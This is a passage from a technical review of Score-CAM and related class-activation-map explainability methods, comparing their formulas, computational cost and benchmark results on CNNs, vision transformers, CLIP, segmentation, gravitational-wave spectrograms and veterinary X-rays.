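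Byun and Lee compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by ADCC, the composite of Average Drop, Coherency and Complexity:

| Network | ADCC: Score-CAM | ADCC: ReciproCAM | Average Drop: Score-CAM | Average Drop: ReciproCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 81.66 | 80.27 | 26.13% | 21.51% |
| ResNet-18 | 77.30 | 79.08 | 12.81% | 20.68% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.14 | 80.84 | 8.61% | 15.69% |
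| ResNet-101 | 78.55 | 81.38 | 7.20% | 15.07% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.38 | 79.10 | 7.20% | 13.70% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 75.60 | 80.74 | 5.37% | 12.03% |

ReciproCAM has a higher ADCC than Score-CAM on five networks, even though its Average Drop is much larger. Its advantage comes from darker heatmaps, which lower Complexity (33% against 42% on ResNet-50). The two methods have nearly equal insertion and deletion scores on ResNet-50. Byun and Lee took Score-CAM's results from an earlier study by Poppi and colleagues instead of running the method again. Grad-CAM's ADCC on ResNet-50 differs by 3.4 points between that study and Cai's, which is more than ReciproCAM's 2.7-point lead over Score-CAM.

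The two groups also disagree about what a good heatmap looks like. A photograph in *Score-CAM* shows a kite, the bird of prey, next to another bird. Score-CAM highlights both birds, which its developers present as a strength. Byun and Lee consider it a fault, because their ResNet-50 gives "kite" a probability of 97% and the other bird belongs to a different species. The second bird could still have raised the "kite" score, so this example doesn't show which group is right.

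### Averaging over noise and over faded images

Other variants accept Score-CAM's cost, or multiply it, in the hope of better weights. Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020), in *SS-CAM*, aimed at heatmaps that spread beyond the object. They borrowed the remedy from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. SS-CAM scores $N$ noisy versions of each masked image and uses the average as the weight:

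$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[S_c\left(X \circ (H^k + \varepsilon_i)\right) - S_c(X_b)\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise from a normal distribution. A second version adds the noise to the masked image, making the network's input $X \circ H^k + \varepsilon_i$. With $N = 10$, VGG16 needs 5,120 masked passes, and with $N = 35$, which the SS-CAM paper uses for its pictures, it needs 17,920. Unlike Score-CAM, SS-CAM can give different results each time it is run, because each run draws new noise.

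The formulas in *SS-CAM* leave unclear whether the noise comes before or after the rescaling. The order matters because the noise level is 2, which would overwhelm a mask that runs from 0 to 1 but would be mild on a raw feature map with values up to 40.

The reported gains are very small. On 2,000 images with VGG16, Average Drop was 89.0% for the first version of SS-CAM, 90.2% for the second and 90.1% for Score-CAM. Average Increase was 0.65% for both versions and 0.60% for Score-CAM, a difference of one image. In head-to-head comparisons, Score-CAM beat each version of SS-CAM slightly more often than it lost. The insertion and deletion scores come from one photograph of a coonhound, on which the first version was better at insertion and much worse at deletion.

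The second version did best in a test where ten participants with no background in deep learning looked at 250 images and picked the heatmap that gave the most insight into the object. They chose the second version in 20.6% of cases and Score-CAM in 14.9%. The test measures how convincing a heatmap looks to someone who knows what the object is, not whether it shows what the network used.

Naidu, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *IS-CAM*, replaced the noise with fading. Their model is integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, so that saturation at the end of the path matters less. IS-CAM likewise scores each masked image at several strengths and takes the average:

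$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[S_c\left(\tfrac{i}{N}\, X \circ H^k\right) - S_c(X_b)\right]$$

This formula follows the paper's description, in which the strength rises from 0 to 1. The printed update rule instead adds each new faded image to the sum of the earlier ones. With $N = 15$, the last image then has seven times the normal contrast and no longer resembles a photograph.

Score-CAM may not need this correction, since it never measures a slope. In the two-colour example, using the CIC as the weight gives red 76% of the total. Averaging over all strengths from 0 to 1 gives red 2.4 and green 0.625, which raises red's share to 79%. Red's true share of the logit is 73%, so averaging makes the weights slightly less accurate in this example.

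Naidu and colleagues compared all three methods on 2,000 images. The insertion and deletion scores come from the VGG16 tests, in which the two variants used $N = 15$.

| | Masked passes for VGG16 | Average Drop: VGG16 | Average Drop: ResNet | Average Drop: SqueezeNet | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 512 | 66.0% | 64.2% | 13.4% | 48.2% | 9.9% |
| SS-CAM | 7,680 | 79.2% | 64.5% | 12.1% | 45.9% | 11.5% |
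| IS-CAM | 7,680 | 63.3% | 64.9% | 13.0% | 48.1% | 9.9% |

IS-CAM's gains are almost entirely in Average Drop and Average Increase, two metrics that favour methods that work by masking. It doesn't improve insertion or deletion, and on VGG16 its lead in energy inside the object's box is only 0.1 percentage points. In the IS-CAM paper's comparison, SS-CAM does worse than Score-CAM on both insertion and deletion, although the IS-CAM and SS-CAM papers share two authors.

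Score-CAM's Average Drop on VGG16 is 31.5% in the original paper, 66.0% in *IS-CAM* and 90.1% in *SS-CAM*. Because the set-up can change the result by almost 60 points, a gain of one to three points is weak evidence of improvement and does not justify fifteen times the computation. Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, also consider IS-CAM's computational demands a barrier to real-time use. Their formulas for IS-CAM and SS-CAM include a channel softmax that the original formulas lack, so software based on their survey may produce different heatmaps.

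Augmented Score-CAM multiplies the passes for a different purpose. Eshghi and colleagues list it among the methods that try to recover finer spatial detail. Augmentation means running the method on altered copies of the photograph, for example shifted or rotated ones, and lining up the heatmaps again afterwards. If $T_l$ is one such alteration and $L$ the number of copies, the simplest combination is

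$$\text{heatmap} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} T_l^{-1}\left(\text{Score-CAM}(T_l(X))\right)$$

Each shift places the grid of cells slightly differently over the object, so the copies' heatmaps together contain detail that a single heatmap lacks. A plain average blurs much of this detail, and recovering it fully requires solving for the fine heatmap that would best reproduce all the coarse ones. Both approaches require $L$ complete runs of Score-CAM, so ten copies on VGG16 would need more than 5,000 passes. The alterations may also change what the network detects.

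### Changing the mask with a tanh gate

*ScoreCAM++* changes how a feature map becomes a mask, at no extra cost in passes. The change is aimed at the weak channels that Score-CAM's rescaling turns into full-strength masks. ScoreCAM++ replaces the plain rescaling with a gate that suppresses low values, for which it uses the hyperbolic tangent:

$$\tanh(x) = \frac{e^x - e^{-x}}{e^x + e^{-x}}$$

This function stays close to $x$ for small values and levels off at 1 for large ones. If it acts directly on a feature map's values, a map that peaks at 0.1 becomes a mask that peaks at 0.1, while one that peaks at 40 becomes a mask that peaks at 1. The weak channel's mask then lets almost none of the input through to the network, so the channel can't get a high weight.

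If the gate works this way, its drawback is that it removes most of the difference between large activations. Because $\tanh(3)$ is already 0.995, values of 3 and 40 become nearly equal in the mask. A strong channel's mask would then be nearly binary, with the hard edges that Score-CAM's soft masks avoid. The effect would also depend on the scale of the layer's activations, which differs between networks.

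Eshghi and colleagues cite a lower Average Drop as the improvement over Score-CAM. A brighter heatmap alone can lower Average Drop, so the improvement needs support from another kind of test.

### Combining scores with gradients

Li and colleagues designed FD-CAM to address two problems. Many channels in a layer are near copies of one another, so removing just one may change little. If the class already has a low probability, as "tiger cat" may in a photograph dominated by a dog, masking changes its score too little to tell the channels apart.

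For the first problem, FD-CAM switches similar channels together. It measures the similarity of two feature maps by the cosine of the angle between their lists of values, and gives each channel a group made up of the 5% of channels most similar to it, or about 26 in VGG16. The group's importance is the average of what the score loses without it and what the score is with nothing else:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(S - S_{\setminus G_k}\right) + S_{G_k}\right]$$

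$S$ is the original score, $S_{\setminus G_k}$ the score without the group of channel $k$, and $S_{G_k}$ the score with only that group switched on. For the second problem, FD-CAM brings in Grad-CAM's weight. It rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 across the channels, writes them as $\hat{s}_k$ and $\hat{w}_k$, and combines them:

$$\alpha_k = \hat{w}_k\, e^{\hat{s}_k} - 0.5$$

FD-CAM takes 1,024 score computations for VGG16, twice as many as Score-CAM. But it switches feature maps on or off instead of masking the image, so each computation involves only the layers after those maps. If the software starts from the stored maps, the total computation is equivalent to about eight full passes through the network.

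FD-CAM multiplies the score term by the rescaled gradient, so the channel with the lowest gradient in the layer gets the lowest weight, however high its score. In the two-colour example, red and green have gradients of 0 and 1 and group scores of 4 and 1.5. After rescaling, red has $\hat{w} = 0$ and $\hat{s} = 1$, and green has the reverse. Red's weight is $0 \cdot e - 0.5 = -0.5$ and green's is $1 \cdot 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. FD-CAM therefore counts red, the more important colour, as evidence against the class. With hundreds of channels the rescaling is less extreme, because some gradients are usually negative and a saturated channel then falls somewhere in the middle.

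Li and colleagues' FD-CAM also outperforms Score-CAM on metrics other than Average Drop. On 2,000 images with VGG16, it scored 0.553 on insertion and 0.100 on deletion, compared with 0.542 and 0.106 for Score-CAM. Ablation-CAM, which is much simpler, came close with 0.550 and 0.101. Most of the improvement may therefore come from switching feature maps on or off instead of masking the image, and not from FD-CAM's use of groups or gradients.

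Another hybrid, Grad++Score-CAM, combines Grad-CAM++'s sensitivity with Score-CAM's weights. Sahar and colleagues warn that combining the two may amplify irrelevant regions and blur the heatmap's edges in crowded scenes.

### Optimising the weights for each image

Score-CAM tests each feature map separately but displays their weighted sum, which it never tests. Zhang and colleagues close that gap with Opti-CAM, which looks for the set of weights whose combined heatmap works best as a mask. If $H_\alpha$ is the weighted sum $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$ after enlarging and rescaling, Opti-CAM chooses

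$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha}\ S_c\left(X \circ H_\alpha\right)$$

It starts from initial weights, runs the masked image through the network, uses backpropagation to compute how the logit depends on each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats. The amount of computation depends on the number of steps, not the number of channels. A run of 100 steps takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes on both VGG16 and ResNet-50. Unlike Score-CAM's forward passes, these steps can't share a batch, because each one needs the result of the step before.

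Unlike Grad-CAM, Opti-CAM uses gradients only to guide its search for weights, and the final weights depend on the logit the search reaches. Saturation can still stop the search early if no small change in the weights raises the logit.

The best mask doesn't necessarily reflect how much each part of the image matters, as the two-colour example shows. With equal weights, the two maps sum to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) after rescaling. The masked image then has a logit of 4 + 1 = 5, the highest that any choice of weights can reach. So Opti-CAM weights red and green equally, although removing red lowers the logit by 4 and removing green lowers it by only 1.5. Every pixel needed to reach the highest logit is equally bright in the mask, whichever colour it is.

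Opti-CAM maximises almost exactly what Average Drop and Average Gain measure, so its good results on them are weak evidence of faithfulness. Opti-CAM did worse than Score-CAM in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' test with a blocked region, which doesn't score methods on that quantity.

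## Does Score-CAM work on transformers, on CLIP and outside classification?

Score-CAM needs a network's feature maps to use as masks and a single number to score each masked image. A convolutional classifier provides both. A vision transformer has class scores but no convolutional feature maps. A segmentation network has feature maps, but it produces a separate output for every pixel instead of a single score. Eshghi and colleagues list other outputs that a CAM can explain, including one box from an object detector and the similarity between an image and a text. Score-CAM runs on all of these once someone chooses the maps and the number, but those choices affect how trustworthy its heatmaps are.

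### Turning tokens into feature maps

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a common version, turns a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each. It adds a class token, which gathers information for the classification and has no position in the image. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each token take in information from all the others.

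To get feature maps, software drops the class token and arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 × 14 grid. The first number of every token forms one map, the second number forms another, and so on, giving 768 channels. The rest of Score-CAM stays the same, with 768 masked images. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that the grid is only a visualisation device and doesn't mean the transformer represents space this way internally.

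Wall and colleagues describe six places in each layer that the tokens can come from, and note that pytorch-grad-cam users commonly take the output of the first normalisation step. They also examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or related methods to vision transformers, and found that most don't fully explain how they adapted the method, so readers often can't tell what a heatmap was computed from.

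Score-CAM can produce a misleading heatmap when applied to the last layer of a vision transformer. Most vision transformers classify an image from the final class token alone, so the final patch tokens have no effect on the output. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) therefore uses the layer before the last for most classifiers. DINOv2 is an exception because its classifier also uses the average of the final patch tokens. With Grad-CAM, the mistake is obvious because the gradients of the unused tokens are zero, which leaves the heatmap blank. With Score-CAM, the unused tokens still produce masks and the masked images still get scores, so the heatmap may look plausible.

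### Why token channels can make poor masks

Token channels have negative as well as positive values, unlike convolutional feature maps taken after a ReLU. The normalisation step subtracts each token's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each channel. Score-CAM's rescaling then sets each channel's most negative value to 0, even if that value is the channel's strongest response.

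Suppose a channel has the values (−3, 0, 1, 0) over four patches. Its mask is (0, 0.75, 1, 0.75), which hides the patch with the strongest response and keeps the two zero-response patches at three-quarters strength. The channel's sign is also arbitrary, because reversing it in the normalisation step and reversing the matching weights in the next layer would leave the network's outputs unchanged. But the channel's values would become (3, 0, −1, 0) and its mask (1, 0.25, 0, 0.25), which is 1 minus the first mask. Grad-CAM doesn't have this problem because the gradient changes sign along with the channel.

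Negative values also let one channel cancel another in the final sum, and the ReLU then removes every cell with a negative total.

The other difficulty is that attention mixes information across the image. A token at a patch of sky may have a high value because of a dog on the other side of the photograph. The resulting mask would then show the sky and hide the dog. Convolutions also mix positions, but each layer reaches only neighbouring cells. Wall and colleagues warn that tokens in deeper layers often lose the strict spatial structure of convolutional maps. *TextCAM* (2025) reports that this mixing can make channel weights, such as those from Grad-CAM, less stable on some transformers.

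Score-CAM's best published result on a transformer may be on Swin-Tiny, where it clearly beat LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ on the composite measure ARCC. Swin mixes less information across the image because it restricts attention to small windows, and the test took its maps from an early stage, before information had travelled far.

There is less evidence on how well Score-CAM works on ordinary vision transformers. *Group Generalized Mean Pooling for Vision Transformer* (2022) uses Score-CAM on ViT-B/16 to compare ways of pooling, but shows the heatmaps without measuring their accuracy. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tests BiCAM, a method designed for transformers, by removing the 196 patches in order of importance and in reverse order. On ImageNet, BiCAM separated important from unimportant patches better (0.382) than attention rollout (0.269), which combines attention weights across layers,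 but the test didn't include Score-CAM.

RISE avoids the problem of token channels because its masks are random. On ViT-B/16, Sahar and colleagues measured an Average Drop of 20.2% for RISE, close to the best result, 19.2% for their own method, ADAPT-CAM. Average Drop favours methods that mask the image, but RISE's result suggests that masking can work on a transformer without using its tokens as masks.

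### CLIP and gScoreCAM

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each produces a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how well the text fits the image. Score-CAM can use this similarity in place of a class score. For example, if the user types "racket", each feature map's weight depends on how well the image masked by that map matches the word. The image encoder can be a convolutional network or a transformer.

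The scale of the similarity matters if the weights go through a softmax over channels. Suppose two masked images have cosine similarities of 0.25 and 0.20. The softmax gives the first map only 1.05 times the weight of the second, so the heatmap is close to a plain average of the maps. CLIP multiplies the cosine by a learned factor, about 100 in the released models, which raises the ratio to $e^5$, or about 148.

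Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *gScoreCAM*, wanted to make Score-CAM faster on CLIP and reduce noise from irrelevant channels. They mainly used RN50x16, an enlarged ResNet-50 whose last layer has 3,072 channels of 12 × 12 cells. Their method takes the following steps:

1. Run the image and text through CLIP, and store the feature maps.
2. Run one backward pass and average the gradient over each map.
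3. Keep the 300 channels with the highest averages.
4. Mask the image with each of the 300 maps and compute its similarity to the text.
5. Turn the similarities into weights with a channel softmax and add up the 300 weighted maps.

The gradients decide only which channels take part, and the weights still come from masked images.

Chen and colleagues tested how well the heatmaps locate objects named in the text. They drew a box around the largest bright region and counted it as correct if its overlap with the annotated box was at least half the area the two boxes cover together. For ImageNet-v2, they averaged the accuracy over three overlap thresholds. They also tested on COCO, which has crowded scenes, and PartImageNet, where the targets are parts such as a bird's wing.

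| Method | Image encoder | ImageNet-v2 | COCO | PartImageNet | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | RN50x16 | 38.90% | 11.59% | 10.91% | 0.21 |
| Group-CAM | RN50x16 | 50.85% | 13.06% | 6.16% | 1.99 |
| RISE | RN50x16 | 41.39% | 7.26% | 8.69% | 166.57 |
| Score-CAM | RN50x16 | 57.78% | 20.43% | 15.76% | 55.75 |
| gScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 56.61% | 20.83% | 16.34% | 7.40 |
| gScoreCAM | ViT-B/32 | 45.26% | 12.73% | 10.67% | 0.84 |
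| HilaCAM | ViT-B/32 | 47.79% | 12.82% | 11.80% | 0.26 |

On the convolutional encoder, Score-CAM and gScoreCAM are almost equally accurate and much more accurate than the other methods, and gScoreCAM is about eight times faster than Score-CAM. gScoreCAM did better on small objects and in scenes with at least four classes, while Score-CAM did better on large objects. Still, four out of five boxes on COCO were wrong. A fixed bright spot in the centre of every image would score 52.5% on ImageNet-v2, so the results there look better than they are.

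In gScoreCAM, choosing channels by gradient gives accuracy only one or two percentage points higher than choosing them at random. With 300 random channels, accuracy was 55.12% on ImageNet-v2 and 18.55% on COCO. Most of the time saving is therefore possible without gradients.

Grad-CAM probably does poorly on CLIP because its final ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, removes much of the heatmap. About 47% of its channel weights were negative, and when Chen and colleagues averaged its weighted maps over 4,000 samples, the average was negative everywhere. Score-CAM avoids this because its weights are positive.

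To apply gScoreCAM to the transformer encoder ViT-B/32, Chen and colleagues rearranged the tokens of the second-last layer into 768 maps of 7 × 7 cells. With this encoder, gScoreCAM did slightly worse than HilaCAM, which uses the transformer's attention, and both scored below the fixed central spot on ImageNet-v2. Chen and colleagues conclude that gScoreCAM doesn't generalise well to transformers. The comparison with RN50x16 doesn't isolate the effect of tokens, because the two encoders also differ in accuracy and grid size.

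### DecomCAM and a conflicting result

*DecomCAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) combines channels before masking. It multiplies each feature map by its Grad-CAM weight, keeps the 100 maps with the highest gradients and uses a singular value decomposition to extract the ten strongest spatial patterns. Each pattern becomes a mask that keeps one region of the image sharp and blurs the rest. The pattern's weight is the gain in similarity over a fully blurred image, after a channel softmax. This takes only about a dozen forward passes and one backward pass.

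(The sign problem of token channels returns here. A singular value decomposition determines each pattern only up to its sign, so rescaling can produce either a mask or its opposite unless the software fixes the sign.)

Yang and colleagues report that DecomCAM locates objects much better than earlier methods, but their box test left out Score-CAM and gScoreCAM. Chen and colleagues had already published higher results for both on the same datasets and encoders:

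| | ImageNet-v2: RN50x4 | ImageNet-v2: RN50x16 | COCO: RN50x4 | COCO: RN50x16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 57.99% | 57.78% | 21.31% | 20.43% |
| gScoreCAM | 58.76% | 56.61% | 22.17% | 20.83% |
| DecomCAM | 57.01% | 46.49% | 17.83% | 13.90% |

The results should be comparable, because both papers give identical figures for Grad-CAM in all four columns.

Score-CAM did much worse in Yang and colleagues' other tests, which used a smaller encoder, RN50. In the pointing game on photographs from Pascal VOC, the brightest point fell on the object in 67.3% of cases for Score-CAM, 82.9% for Grad-CAM and 86.9% for DecomCAM. This may be consistent with the box results. A box is correct only if the bright region has roughly the right extent, and a broad, noisy heatmap can meet that condition even when its brightest point misses the object.

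In the remaining test, Score-CAM did worse than both Grad-CAM and DecomCAM, which is harder to reconcile with its good results elsewhere. Yang and colleagues measured how well CLIP did on 10,000 ImageNet images when they kept only the highlighted pixels and when they removed them. Score-CAM scored 44.5 for keeping, where higher is better, and 15.1 for removing, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 47.6 and 12.8, and DecomCAM 52.7 and 12.9. The keeping test resembles the way Score-CAM sets its weights, so it should have favored Score-CAM. If the software used unscaled cosines in the channel softmax, Score-CAM's heatmaps would have been close to plain averages of the feature maps, which could explain its worse scores. DecomCAM was also about 250 times faster, at 0.18 seconds per image against 45.

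### A single score for a segmentation network

A segmentation network gives every pixel its own class scores, so the user has to combine them into one number. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, describe two options. One is the mean logit over all $N$ pixels:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} f(X)_{ij}$$

where $f(X)_{ij}$ is the logit of class $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$. The other is the overlap between the region the network marks in the masked image, $Y_k$, and the region it marks in the full image, $Y$. The usual measure is the Dice coefficient, in which both regions are grids of zeros and ones:

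$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\sum_{i,j} Y_{k,ij}\,Y_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\left(Y_{k,ij} + Y_{ij}\right)}$$

It is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

Talies and colleagues used a U-Net, a common segmentation network, to find the tips of fatigue cracks in aluminium sheets. Its input is a 256 × 256 grid of how far each point on the surface has moved. They compared Grad-CAM and three related gradient-based methods with Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM, which takes the main pattern of the feature maps without using a class score.

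Talies and colleagues measured correctness by deletion, adding noise to the highlighted pixels first, and completeness by insertion, restoring those pixels first. In both tests they tracked the Dice coefficient instead of a class probability. Compactness was the share of pixels needed to reach a Dice coefficient of 0.8. The gradient-based methods did significantly better on all three. The two groups were about equal on continuity, the similarity of heatmaps from successive stages of a growing crack. They judged Score-CAM unsuitable for this network and task.

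The scores may be part of the reason. In the training data, a crack tip covers only 5 × 5 of the 65,536 pixels. Raising the logits of those 25 pixels by 10 raises the mean logit by 0.004, which changes a channel's weight by only 0.4% after a softmax over channels. Averaging also shrinks Grad-CAM's weights, but by the same factor for every channel, so rescaling the heatmap reverses the effect. The Dice coefficient responds strongly to the crack tip, but it lies between 0 and 1, so the softmax limits the differences in weight, as it does for probabilities. Averaging the logits over only the pixels that the network marked as crack tip would avoid both problems.

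Masking also suits this kind of input badly. If $u$ is the displacement along a line and $h$ the mask, the slope of the masked displacement is

$$\frac{d(hu)}{dx} = h\,\frac{du}{dx} + u\,\frac{dh}{dx}$$

The first term is the real stretching of the metal, reduced by the mask. The second is false stretching that the mask creates wherever it fades. A network trained to find cracks from displacements may respond to this false stretching, so even a soft mask can add evidence that wasn't in the measurement.

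### Where Score-CAM won: gravitational waves

In *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae*, Sasaoka, Koyama and colleagues (2023) added simulated signals from exploding stars to real detector noise. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish noise from nine types of signal using spectrograms, which show a signal's strength at each time and frequency. Its accuracy was 98.4% for sources about 3,300 light years away.

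| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 30.70% | 17.58% | 9.61% |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | 1.30% | 1.40% | 1.96% |

Score-CAM won on both measures, but both use the same kind of test as Score-CAM itself, and Poppi and colleagues showed that even a meaningless heatmap can do well on them. Sasaoka and colleagues also used the CIC itself as the weight, without a channel softmax, so the result is only weak evidence about Algorithm 1. Masking is more natural in a spectrogram than in a photograph, because a black area in a spectrogram means a weak signal.

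In one example, Score-CAM highlighted an arch near 1 kHz that the two gradient-based methods barely picked up. The arch matches a known vibration of the newly formed neutron star, which gives the result some independent support. Score-CAM also helped explain a misclassified signal by highlighting a burst of detector noise, and Sasaoka and colleagues suggest adding more such bursts to the training data.

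### A mixed result: veterinary X-rays

*Comparative evaluation of CAM methods for enhancing explainability in veterinary radiography* (Dusza, Banzato and colleagues, 2025) reports how three veterinarians rated heatmaps from eleven methods. The heatmaps explained the predictions of a ResNet-18 that detects nine conditions or objects in chest X-rays of dogs. For each X-ray, the veterinarians picked the best heatmap and scored the others from 1 to 5 on colour and location.

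| | All classes | Alveolar pattern | Bronchial pattern | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenGradCAM | 2.57 | 3.00 | 3.14 | 3.31 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 2.51 | 2.50 | 2.81 | 2.47 |
| Score-CAM | 2.40 | 3.36 | 3.03 | 2.33 |
| HiResCAM | 2.18 | 1.81 | 2.44 | 2.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.07 | 2.11 | 2.31 | 2.11 |

The veterinarians picked Score-CAM as the best method more often than any other, 31 times for colour and 31 times for location, but its mean score ranked fifth of eleven. Its scores varied the most, so it seems to have produced some of the best heatmaps and some of the worst. It ranked first for alveolar pattern (cloudiness that appears when fluid or cells fill the air spaces of the lung) and second to last for fluid around the lungs.

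Small differences in these ratings probably mean little. In a ResNet, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should give identical heatmaps if the feature maps come from the end of the last block, because the class score has the same derivative with respect to every cell of a feature map. Yet their ratings differ by 0.30 for alveolar pattern and 0.56 for an enlarged heart. Either the veterinarians rated identical heatmaps differently or the feature maps came from another point in the network. Score-CAM's lead of 1.25 over Grad-CAM for alveolar pattern is much larger and was statistically significant, but its overall lead of 0.33 could easily be noise.

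The ratings measure whether a heatmap matches what a veterinarian would look at, not whether it shows what the network used. Dusza and colleagues also found that none of the eleven methods substantially improved the veterinarians' confidence in a diagnosis.
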